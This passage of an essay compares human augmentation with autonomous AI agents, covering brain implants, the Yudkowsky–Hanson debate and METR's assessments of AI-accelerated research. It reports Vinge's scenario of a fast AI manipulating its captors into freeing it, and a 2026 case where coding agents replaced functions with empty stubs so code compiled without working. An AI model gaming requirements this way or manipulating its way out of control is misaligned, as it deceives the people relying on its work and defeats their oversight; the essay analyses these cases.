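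Angle defends high-capacity implants on other grounds. He imagines a game in which a player sees a picture and makes a one-bit decision, shooting a basketball into the left hoop for a cat or the right hoop for a dog. A paralysed player could take part by hearing "It's a cat" and answering "Left", but would miss everything enjoyable about the game. For people who have lost sight or movement, regaining the experience may matter more than the number of bits. I find this a better argument than the one about keeping up with AI, but it is an argument for restoring what most people already have.

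### Devices that come off

The experience of Neuralink's first patient illustrates Chislenko's point that the body has no "clean internal interfaces". Noland Arbaugh received his implant in January 2024, and some of its electrode threads then retracted. The company changed its methods for later patients. Vance notes in *The Merge*, a profile of Arbaugh for LIFE magazine, that the first implant was by definition the worst that Neuralink would ever make. Arbaugh had good reason to accept it, since he had been using a stick in his mouth to tap a screen. A healthy buyer would have less reason to accept an early implant, because they could use next year's phone instead.

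In *Redesigning Humans* (2002), Stock expected people to prefer devices they could take off, because these are easier to replace and don't require surgery. Bostrom agreed that keeping machines outside the body makes upgrades easier. The founder of Bridge Neurotech, who designed a chip that Neuralink licensed for its early implants, told Infobae that nobody really wants a hole in the head.

An external device can also feel internal, so making a tool feel like part of the user may not require an implant. Chislenko described "pseudo implants", such as a filter that highlights your name on a page long enough to catch your eye but too briefly for you to notice the highlighting. You would seem to find your name as easily as you notice a loud noise.

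Preferences could still change, because the practical objections would weaken if surgery became as routine as laser eye treatment or if robots like Kurzweil's could be injected. MIT Media Lab's *Merging brain and AI at the nanoscale* describes work on tiny electronic devices that reach the brain without surgery and might one day act as artificial neurons. Bostrom's objection about understanding would still apply to any device that only delivered data faster.

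### Adding brain tissue, or another brain

Some proposals try to raise the speed limit itself. tsvibt, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, dismisses ordinary brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce", because nobody knows how to write a program whose output would help neurons think. Neurons, on the other hand, already learn to work with other neurons. The proposal is to connect them to more of their own kind:

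- Electrodes in one part of the brain would record activity, and electrodes in a distant part of the same brain would reproduce it.
- The same equipment could join the brains of two people.
- A person's brain could also connect to neurons growing in a dish.

One argument for using wires to connect areas within a single brain comes from anatomy. Long-range nerve fibres take up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's, so connections between distant areas seem to be valuable enough to justify the space they need. Wires might carry the same signals in less space. They could also create new connections, such as one from areas involved in planning to the visual system, in the hope that the person would learn to see patterns in her own thinking.

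The obstacles are severe. By tsvibt's estimate, current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. Even a million new connections would be only about half a per cent of the roughly 200 million fibres that already join the brain's two halves, and the adult brain may already have all the long-range connections it can use. tsvibt advises against trying any of this without much more study.

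Joining two people might need fewer connections, but it isn't clear what they would gain over talking. Experimenters have managed only very simple versions. BrainNet, a 2019 experiment, used scalp electrodes to read two players' yes-or-no decisions about whether to turn a block in a game like Tetris. Magnetic pulses to a third player's brain then conveyed the decisions as flashes of light. The first two players could have conveyed the same information by nodding. Nobody has shown that linked people, or a person linked to extra tissue, can solve a problem that they could not solve before.

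### A wider link to the same agent

CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (November 2026) reported that a participant in Neuralink's speech trial was using his implant to give commands to Grok, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. Neuralink had tested this with one person and published no figures for speed or accuracy. Controlling an agent this way could give someone who can neither speak nor use their hands much more independence.

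It is also about as literal a connection between a brain and an AI system as anyone has made, but it doesn't change the agent. Grok can do the same tasks for someone who types the request, works no faster when the request comes from an implant, and can keep working after the person falls asleep. The implant changes who can give the command, and perhaps how quickly, but not whether the agent needs a person or how it fills in details the command leaves out.

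So the implants now in trials change how much information can pass between brain and computer, but they hardly change the question of how an aided person differs from a separate agent. Additional brain tissue or Kurzweil's artificial cortex would change more, because the person herself might then think faster or hold more in mind at once. Kurzweil expected the artificial part to do most of the thinking eventually. We would then have to ask what the biological part still added, as we would ask what a navigator adds on a ship that can steer itself.

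## The view that a separate agent is a different kind of thing

An agent that takes commands through an implant can keep working after its user falls asleep. Some writers think this independence begins to make agents different in kind from augmentation. A longer lever moves a heavier stone, but a person still has to choose the stone, push the lever and make the next lever. These writers argue that a capable enough agent could do all of this itself.

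### Good's machine and Vinge's rabbits

Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that designs machines better than people do, and Good had to explain why anyone would build one. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in making a machine as intelligent as a man, since human brains were easier to make the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price. He gave no basis for that figure, though it is hard to see why machine design should stop at the human level.

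Good also discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its job. He replied that such a machine could improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment. This problem does not arise with a tool such as a lever, which has no interests of its own. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain", because it might make the human race redundant.

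Vinge compared people who hoped to use such a machine as a tool to rabbits who hoped to use humans. To make an argument about control, he imagined a prisoner locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does. The prisoner could spend three years working out what to tell them while about a minute and a half passed outside. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually find "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

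He considered faster thinking less dangerous than better thinking. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", which is human-level thought sped up, from a "strong" kind that thinks better, because a dog's mind running very fast might live through a thousand years without reaching a single human insight.

The comparison with rabbits is imperfect because rabbits did not design humans, whereas engineers can at least try to build a machine whose goal is to help. Vinge imagined a willing servant with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. He doubted that competition would allow such a machine, because he thought rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than its rivals. Whether a superhuman machine would be a tool therefore depends on its goals as well as its ability.

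### What comes with being software

In a passage of *Superintelligence* reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, Bostrom listed ten advantages of digital minds. Copying is perhaps the most important. A skilled digital worker can quickly be copied onto every available computer, while a new person starts out helpless and remembers nothing of what her parents learned. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) put the cost of raising a child in the United States at $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, and noted that the child may not start productive work until years after that.

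A human-machine team can copy only the machine. An engineer who supervises 64 agents through an eight-hour day has seven and a half minutes for each, and with 640 agents she would have 45 seconds. The team can keep growing only if most of the agents work with almost no supervision. Bostrom added that a billion copies could pool everything they had learned in the past hour if they stored it in a common format, while the engineer would still have to read it.

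Speed is harder to compare. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. But a computer may need an enormous number of cycles for one step of thought, so it doesn't necessarily think ten million times as fast. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) expected better algorithms to matter more than speed, and pointed out that the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest neurons. Small advantages in speed still add up. By Sotala's calculation, a mind that is 10 per cent faster gains more than a month every year.

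A team can share this speed only on steps that need no person, because the human share takes as long as before.

Developers can also edit software directly. Yudkowsky noted that agriculture, science and computers made people more capable without letting anyone enlarge the brain or speed up its neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own design. He compared the brain to undocumented "spaghetti code" that is hard to read, let alone edit. The neural networks behind today's agents are also hard to read. Developers can change any number in them but seldom know what each one does, so they usually retrain the network and test the result.

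Sotala described a way to improve software with little understanding of how it works, by making thousands of copies, trying different changes on them and deleting the copies that are no better. A team could hardly do the same with a human engineer. She can learn and take medicine, but her brain still works much as human brains did before writing was invented.

Working without rest is less distinctive. Brains tire after a few hours, but a ship's crew can work day and night by standing watches, and a mousetrap works unattended. An agent can also deal with new problems overnight, when nobody is thinking about the work. A team with enough people can do the same by working in shifts, though it has to pay them.

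A mind could have any of these properties without being artificial in origin. Bostrom and Sotala also considered uploads, hypothetical minds that began as human brains and now run on computers. An uploaded navigator could think faster than she used to, and a hundred copies of her could sail a hundred ships. Nobody has made an upload, but the idea shows that whether a mind can be copied, sped up or edited depends more on whether it runs as software than on whether it began as a human mind.

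### Goals that nobody chose

An uploaded navigator would presumably keep her own goals, but an artificial agent could have very different ones. The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind can combine great ability with almost any goal. Yudkowsky defended it by describing how to build an example, in which a system that can work out how many paperclips each possible action would produce is connected to machinery that carries out the action with the highest number. If its predictions are good, the

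combined system will be very effective at making paperclips. It won't switch to a goal people like better, because that would lead to fewer paperclips.

Yudkowsky added that most goals are easier to achieve with more energy, materials and intelligence, so agents with very different aims would tend to seek the same resources. An agent with nothing against people could still harm them because they were using something it needed.

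This shows only that such an agent is possible, not that developers are likely to build one. Yudkowsky himself thought that programmers could in principle choose an AI's goals and keep them stable, though with difficulty. Besides, no person chose the basic goals of humans, which come largely from evolution and upbringing. Human goals do, however, fall within a range that other humans know fairly well.

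A human-machine team can also end up pursuing a goal that none of its members chose. If an engineer approves whatever her agent suggests, the team acts on the agent's mistakes about what she wants. But she can still notice and object, whereas an agent working alone has no one to do that.

### Sixty-four agents and one engineer

Agents in 2026 have all these properties to some degree. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an example in unusual detail. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript software, and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the Claude models. In May 2026 he supervised about 64 copies of Claude as they translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors.

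The job took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. By that estimate, the rewrite took about 3% of the time and 1% of the human labour. Nobody tested the estimate, and Sumner's employer sells the agent. But the new version does work. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 of its Rust files in the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code on his own computer.

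Running many copies seems to have contributed more than the speed of any one agent. At their peak, the agents together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or about 20 per copy, which is fast but far below a million times human speed. They also worked through the night, saving 602 sets of changes between 1 and 3 a.m. on 6 May.

Bostrom had expected a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs with a common goal, to avoid the coordination problems of human groups. Sumner's copies shared a goal but still got in each other's way. About two minutes after they started on the full set of files, one copy ran a command that set aside the unfinished changes in a folder others were using. Another command brought changes back, and a third discarded work. Sumner told the copies to stop using such commands and split the copies among four folders.

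Good (1962) suggested that if machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. These copies relied heavily on written guides and shared files, much as human colleagues do, so it seems more natural to count them as several.

A later problem concerned goals. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, or translate into a program the computer could run, the agents replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty ones. The code then met his literal request but didn't do what he wanted. The agents also wrote long comments justifying their workarounds. Sumner added a rule that reviewing agents should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within hours. One edit to the instructions corrected the whole group of agents, although a manager can sometimes correct a group of people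 with a single memo.

Sumner's part took few hours but was important. He decided to translate everything at once and keep the old design, spent about three hours discussing the translation rules with Claude, read the agents' output and judged when the result was good enough to adopt. He and his colleagues also had to deal with 19 known faults introduced by the rewrite. The agents did nearly all the writing, but they worked towards his aim and he corrected them. Sumner concluded that "One engineer can do a lot more today than a year ago", which makes the agents sound like a tool that extends what an engineer can do.

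### More's surge

The philosopher Max More replied to Vinge in 1998 that superintelligence would bring a surge, not a sudden break with the past. He did not doubt that machines would reach human-level intelligence. But humans already had it and had not managed to raise it much further, and he saw no reason why machines should do so at once. He argued that speed of thought would help a machine less than it seemed, because people can already divide a problem among many minds. The machine would also have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower organisations.

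According to More, superintelligence would most likely come from better integration of people and machines. It could then spread widely, and no single machine would make a dramatic difference among billions of augmented humans. That expectation has held up about as poorly as Vinge's belief that augmentation was the easier route, since many of the most capable systems now work without a person.

His point about delay has held up better. Sumner adopted the new Bun on 14 May, but Claude Code did not switch to it until 17 June, and the public version was still a preview in July. Checking and introducing the program took longer than writing it, although agents helped with the security reviews. Software, like Go, is also a favourable case because a computer can run the tests.

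Delays of this kind limit how fast an agent can change the world and affect whether each improvement speeds up the next, but they don't turn the agent into a tool. We don't usually call a human inventor a tool of the economy, even though she also waits for experiments and investors.

Firms and states are a harder case for those who see a difference in kind. In an email discussion of Vinge's ideas (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Damien Sullivan argued that superhuman intelligence had already arrived, because companies produced things no single person fully understood, such as the Boeing 747 and Microsoft Excel. A chief executive had only a human consciousness but made decisions based on far more thinking than one mind could do. On this view, direct links between brains would transform individuals' lives but change little about what large organisations could achieve.

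Organisations have many of the features that make artificial agents seem like a different kind of thing. They can open new branches, work around the clock, rewrite their own rules, outlive their founders and pursue aims that few of their members would have chosen. Yudkowsky used the word "agency" partly to cover well-coordinated groups as well as single minds, so he would not have found it strange to put a firm and an AI in the same class.

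Good's ultraintelligent machine was not self-sufficient either. He expected it to have a large conventional computer "at its beck and call", a multimillion-dollar system for looking up information, and an instructor who would teach it rather like a child. In Engelbart's sense it would be an augmented machine. Sumner's agents likewise needed a compiler, a test suite that people had built up over years, and a computer, which kept running out of disk space. But something can depend on tools without being a tool itself, as a navigator depends on her charts.

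Good also thought that, until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual work would perhaps come from people and machines working closely together, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. But he added that much of the imagination in chess could be reduced to routine, since ideas that demand imagination from an amateur are routine for a master. The partnership would then depend on how much of the person's contribution a machine could learn.

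### When nobody has to agree

Continuous work is a difference of degree, since an organisation can get it from people working in shifts. Speed is also a difference of degree, as long as the machine rarely has to wait for a person. When it often has to wait, better tools bring diminishing gains, and only removing the person from those steps gets past the limit. Being able to edit an agent is a large difference in principle, but a smaller one in practice while developers understand so little of what they are editing.

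An artificial agent can be copied onto another computer, and this difference from a person with tools is harder to explain away. A firm can hire a second navigator, but it cannot duplicate the first with all her experience, even if it gives her better charts and more training.

Firms and states can already put great power behind an aim nobody chose, but they act through people, and people can refuse. Clerks leak documents, soldiers disobey orders and workers strike. A state can usually replace one person who refuses, but it can do very little if most of its staff stop cooperating. An organisation might end this dependence by replacing people with agents that carry out every instruction, whereas hiring more people would not, since they could refuse too.

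This is a difference in kind when judged by what more of the same would produce, and it doesn't require superhuman intelligence. A group of ordinary agents could differ in this way if they could do the whole job and nobody was in a position to stop them. Sumner could have halted the rewrite of Bun on any of its 11 days, so his agents had not reached that point. Whether other agents reach it will depend partly on their ability and partly on how much authority their owners keep.

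## Whether better tools speed up the making of better tools

When Sumner's agents rewrote Bun, they were also improving their own tools, because Anthropic's Claude Code runs on Bun. Programmers have long used older software to write new software. If each better tool made the next one quicker to build, progress could reinforce itself, as Good expected of machines that design machines. People with tools have had thousands of years to start such a process, and in 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated why they apparently hadn't.

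### Engelbart's team as a test case

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool whose staff would improve a set of tools, use the improved versions to improve them further, and continue in a rapid burst until the company could more or less take over the world. He asked when anyone should believe such a plan, and noted that a real team had come fairly close to trying it.

Engelbart treated a person and their tools as one system and wanted to use each gain to produce the next. He understood before almost anyone else that computer tools are unusually good at improving one another, and in 1968 his team showed 1,000 computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Hanson thought conditions were nearly ideal for a team to race ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, and asked what odds an observer should have given that outcome. Engelbart never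 suggested that his team would do this, and it didn't, so Hanson asked why we should expect it of a small group with a self-improving AI.

Yudkowsky replied that better tools had never improved the brain of the person designing them. A word processor makes it easier to move a paragraph, but good sentences and arguments come from mental processes that writers cannot observe, let alone edit. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing comes from using a typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent would be only 2 per cent. Inventing a better computer probably depends even more on these hidden processes. Yudkowsky thought the mouse would have had much more serious consequences if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

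He compared Engelbart's tools to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. A programmer can run it on its own code, but this usually produces the same compiler running faster, with no new optimisation methods. Even if a 20 per cent speedup gave the compiler time to find a few more improvements, the total gain might rise to 24 per cent, then 24.8, and never pass 25, because each round adds only a fifth as much as the one before. For growth to continue, each improvement has to lead to at least one more of the same size.

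Engelbart's team was also small compared with the outside world, which supplied its chips and most of its other technology. If a team creates 1 per cent of the progress it uses, making the team 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by only half a per cent. One reader of the exchange remarked that a computer mouse cannot write software without a person using it.

Yudkowsky had suggested 10 per cent as a generous figure for how much computers help, but Hanson doubted that an office worker with modern tools was only 10 per cent more productive than one with the tools of 1950, especially at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he meant improvement that people could reinvest in making tools, and agreed that computers help far more with particular jobs, such as difficult integrals. Hanson also asked why only changes to the mind should count as self-improvement. Many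 inventions have given people new things to improve, and any of them might have raised the rate of growth, but such changes in the rate have been very rare.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had measurements of how much Engelbart's tools helped his team make the next ones, and Yudkowsky chose his percentages for illustration. But if his explanation is right, tools should start to speed up their own development when they take over the thinking that goes into design, even if nobody changes the designer's brain. Hanson asked another reader why a self-improving AI should be so much more autonomous than a team improving its tools. In 2008 nobody could point to a machine that did much of the designing.

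### The limit set by the human share

The two formulas below illustrate the consequences of an assumption and are not forecasts.

Suppose people must do a share *s* of the work at human speed, and machines do the rest *k* times as fast as before. The whole job then takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k* of its original time, so the speed-up is

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

As the machines get faster, the second term shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/*s* but cannot exceed it. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Because of it, Licklider, with 15 per cent of his thinking time left over, could have worked at most about 6.7 times as fast.

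| Human share | Machines 10 times faster | Machines 100 times faster | Machines 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 34 | 48 | 50 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None from this source |

If people still do 20 per cent of a job, automating the rest can make it at most five times faster, so replacing machines that are 100 times faster than people with ones that are 1,000 times faster gains almost nothing. Automating another 18 per cent, which leaves people with 2 per cent, raises that limit tenfold. Someone who had seen only the early stages might reasonably conclude that automation never produces large gains.

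This is how gradual progress could become abrupt without any sudden invention. If the share of the work done by humans halved every year, the limit it places on speed would double every year, then disappear once no human steps remained. Even then, experiments, computers and factories would still limit the speed.

A program that can change its own rules will not necessarily keep improving. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat built a program called EURISKO, which had rules of thumb for solving problems and rules for inventing new rules, and could change both. It became champion of a war game called Traveller without having played against a person. But its improvements led to fewer and fewer new ones, even though Lenat weeded out bad rules, and eventually it stalled. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the kind of abstract understanding that lets people skip most of the bad options.

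The formula also assumes that the human steps are fixed, but people can rearrange their work. A researcher with cheap computing might run fifty experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run, which would reduce the human share. Agents can also increase that share by producing more work for people to check.

### When growth feeds on itself

The second illustration concerns how each improvement affects the next:

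d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^*p*.

Here *A* is how capable the tools are, d*A*/d*t* is how fast they improve, and *c* is a constant that covers everything else, such as the number of researchers. The exponent *p* describes how strongly present capability contributes to further improvement. If the first doubling takes ten years, later doublings take the following times.

| *p* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
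|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years |
| 0.5 | 14 years | 20 years | 28 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

When *p* is below 1, tools keep improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When *p* is 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. When *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a definite date. When *p* is 2, that happens after twenty years, because the doublings take 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on, which adds up to 20. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some limit that the equation leaves out would slow growth before then.

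Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted that better tools help to make better tools, which is true whenever *p* is above zero. A runaway requires *p* to be above 1.

Hanson had explained in 1998, in a comment on Vinge's ideas, why it might not be. He argued that engineers make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. People who expect an explosion often assume instead that an engineer redesigning itself to be 1 per cent smarter faces an equally hard job however smart it gets. An engineer with twice the ability would then need half the time for each 1 per cent, which makes *p* equal to 2. If the job gets twice as hard every time ability doubles, the two effects cancel and *p* is 1, and if it gets harder faster than that, *p* is below 1. As evidence, Hanson observed that computers and better communication had made engineers much more able over several decades, but Moore's law, the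 regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had not sped up, because design tasks had become harder at the same time.

### Eighteen times the effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated the effective number of researchers working on semiconductors by dividing companies' spending on semiconductor research by the wages of skilled workers. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, the rate of progress for a given amount of research, had fallen by almost 7 per cent a year.

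All those researchers had better computers than their predecessors, and nobody could lay out a modern chip without them. But the industry still had to keep adding people to maintain its pace. This strongly supports Hanson's account of the past.

It is weaker evidence about the future. From 1971 to 2014 chip density doubled about 21 times, so an 18-fold rise in effort means that each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the previous one. In the growth equation, with a fixed number of researchers, *p* would be about 0.8. Companies kept up the pace by hiring more researchers. If machines could do the research, and each doubling of chip density raised the amount they did by more than 14 per cent, each doubling would take less time than the last. *p* would then be above 1, even though ideas were no easier to find.

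That calculation assumes that machines could do all of the research, since any part left to humans would limit the overall pace. Chips are also a favourable case. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity across the American economy fell by about 5 per cent a year, and that progress was much slower than in chips.

### Programmers with AI

Programming is the most obvious place to look for faster toolmaking, since AI systems are made of software. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers. They listed real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster but took 19 per cent longer with it, and afterwards still believed it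 had made them 20 per cent faster.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the slowdown was 2 to 39 per cent, so it may have been small. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models, so the trial is a poor guide to what AI can do for programmers now. It is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much time a tool saves them.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In METR (2026), an update published in February, the returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI and the new ones 4 per cent less, though both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting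 tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but could not say by how much.

Writing code faster doesn't necessarily lead to faster software releases. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied records from more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that companies that introduced coding agents produced 30 per cent more lines of code but did not release significantly more software. The time from submitting a change to adding it to the main program rose by 49 per cent, and the share of changes that reviewers sent back nearly doubled. Because people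 spent longer on review while agents sped up the writing, the human share of the work at these companies may even have grown. But the averages cover companies that used agents in very different ways, and most of the period studied came before the best current agents.

### Inside the companies that build AI

AI companies use the newest models most heavily, so if better tools speed up toolmaking, the effect should appear at those companies first. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to work out what that increase implied for research.

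He assumed that coding had taken half of a researcher's time and that AI had not sped up the other half. If every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers could at most double their output (the 1/*s* limit for a share of 50 per cent) and would have no use for more than twice as much code. They produced eight times as much, which suggests that extra code can partly substitute for other work, much as running extra experiments can substitute for thinking about which one to run. Under a standard economic formula that allows this substitution, a researcher's output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

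Kwa preferred an estimate of about 2.5 but acknowledged that it could be too high, because AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. People may also write code that is barely worth having because writing it has become easy or fun. Kwa's example was colleagues who had generated a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks. Chen and Stratton's results strengthen this worry, since the companies they studied produced more code but no more releases.

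AI research also requires computing power for experiments. Kwa used a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, in which labour counts for 55 per cent and computing for 45, and calculated that researchers who were 2.8 times as productive would make overall progress only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to prepare the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and headcount, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

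The main public evidence is an index that combines results from many tests. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that the acceleration was not simply due to Anthropic increasing its training compute faster than before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. This matches Kwa's figure, but both depend on rough assumptions and may match by luck.

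METR gave little weight to employees' estimates of their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, employees using the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The 2025 trial makes such estimates hard to trust. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole would not move 12 times as fast, because its research also depends on shared resources such as computing.

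METR itself described weaknesses in the assessment. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR saw no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this and changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times.

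Outsiders can check little of METR's work. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most for whether the acceleration can continue. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

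The result does not fit neatly with either side of the 2008 exchange. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous work still played a smaller part. So tools that leave the designer's brain unchanged have probably come close to doubling the pace at which a company makes better tools. A reader of Yudkowsky's account of Engelbart might not expect this. But these tools do much of the intellectual work themselves, and Yudkowsky had predicted that gains would begin to compound once machines could do that. Hanson's argument also still partly holds, because the speedup may be a single jump rather than the start of a continuing acceleration.

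### How far the human share has fallen

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much work people still have to do. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that its agents could complete on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI said that people were still central to the research.

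Suppose, generously, that agents finished their share of the two-to-four-hour tasks instantly and that nobody had to check the results. When agents completed 23 per cent of these tasks, people would still have had to do the other 77 per cent, so the work could have gone at most 1.3 times as fast. By October, with agents completing 46 per cent, the limit would have risen to about 1.9 times. It would reach about 3.2 times at 69 per cent and 12.5 times at 92 per cent. Further progress at the same pace would therefore have a larger and larger effect, provided that people didn't have to spend the time they saved on checking.

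It could also go largely unnoticed outside the companies. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

A company could find out whether the pace is levelling off or still accelerating by recording how many hours people put into each piece of research, including time spent checking agents' work, and how long each comparable improvement takes. It would also have to adjust for growth in staff and computing. Kwa puts the growth in computing at about threefold a year, which could make progress accelerate even if the tools contributed nothing. If each improvement still took less time than the one before after this adjustment, over several generations of models, *p* would be above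 1. If the pace levelled off at about double while agents kept getting better, something other than the agents would be limiting it, and the company could tell from the recorded hours whether it was people.

Test scores alone can't give a value for *p*, because nobody knows how many points on an index make a model twice as good at research. A more direct test would randomly assign research teams either the newest model or last year's, and compare what they achieved with the same computing budget. The company would probably have the same difficulty METR had with its programmers. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power.

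## Whether a person still adds anything to a capable machine

OpenAI's researchers would give up a good deal of computing power to keep their coding agents, so the agents presumably help them. That doesn't show whether the researchers improve on what the agents would do alone. Testing this requires giving the same tasks to people alone, the machine alone and the two together, and scoring all three the same way.

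### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose a navigator and a ship's software plan routes for 100 test voyages. The navigator alone finds the best route for 60 of them, the software alone for 80, and the two together for 75. Together they find 15 more than the navigator does alone but five fewer than the software does alone, so the ship's owner would get better results by using only the software.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "human augmentation" for a team that outperforms the person alone, and "synergy" for one that outperforms both the person alone and the machine alone. The navigator and the software show augmentation without synergy when they choose 75 good routes together, but would show both if they chose 86.

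Augmentation is the more useful measure when the machine won't work alone, perhaps because the law requires a person to decide. Synergy is the relevant measure of whether the person adds anything, but it leaves out tasks that neither the person nor the machine could do alone. The result also depends on which person takes part. For example, an average navigator might make the software's routes worse, while an expert might improve them.

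### Chess

Chess players have tried this for longer than anyone else. In 1993, Vinge proposed tournaments for human-computer teams, hoping they would help research on intelligence amplification as much as letting computers compete had helped AI research. Garry Kasparov organised an "Advanced Chess" match in León, Spain, in 1998, in which he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each used a PC running a chess program. In a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, Kasparov recalls that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3. The programs caught both players' tactical mistakes, so Kasparov's better calculation no longer gave him an advantage.

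The León match suggests that a good aid can narrow the gap between two users even if it helps them both. It measured neither augmentation nor synergy, because the two teams played only each other.

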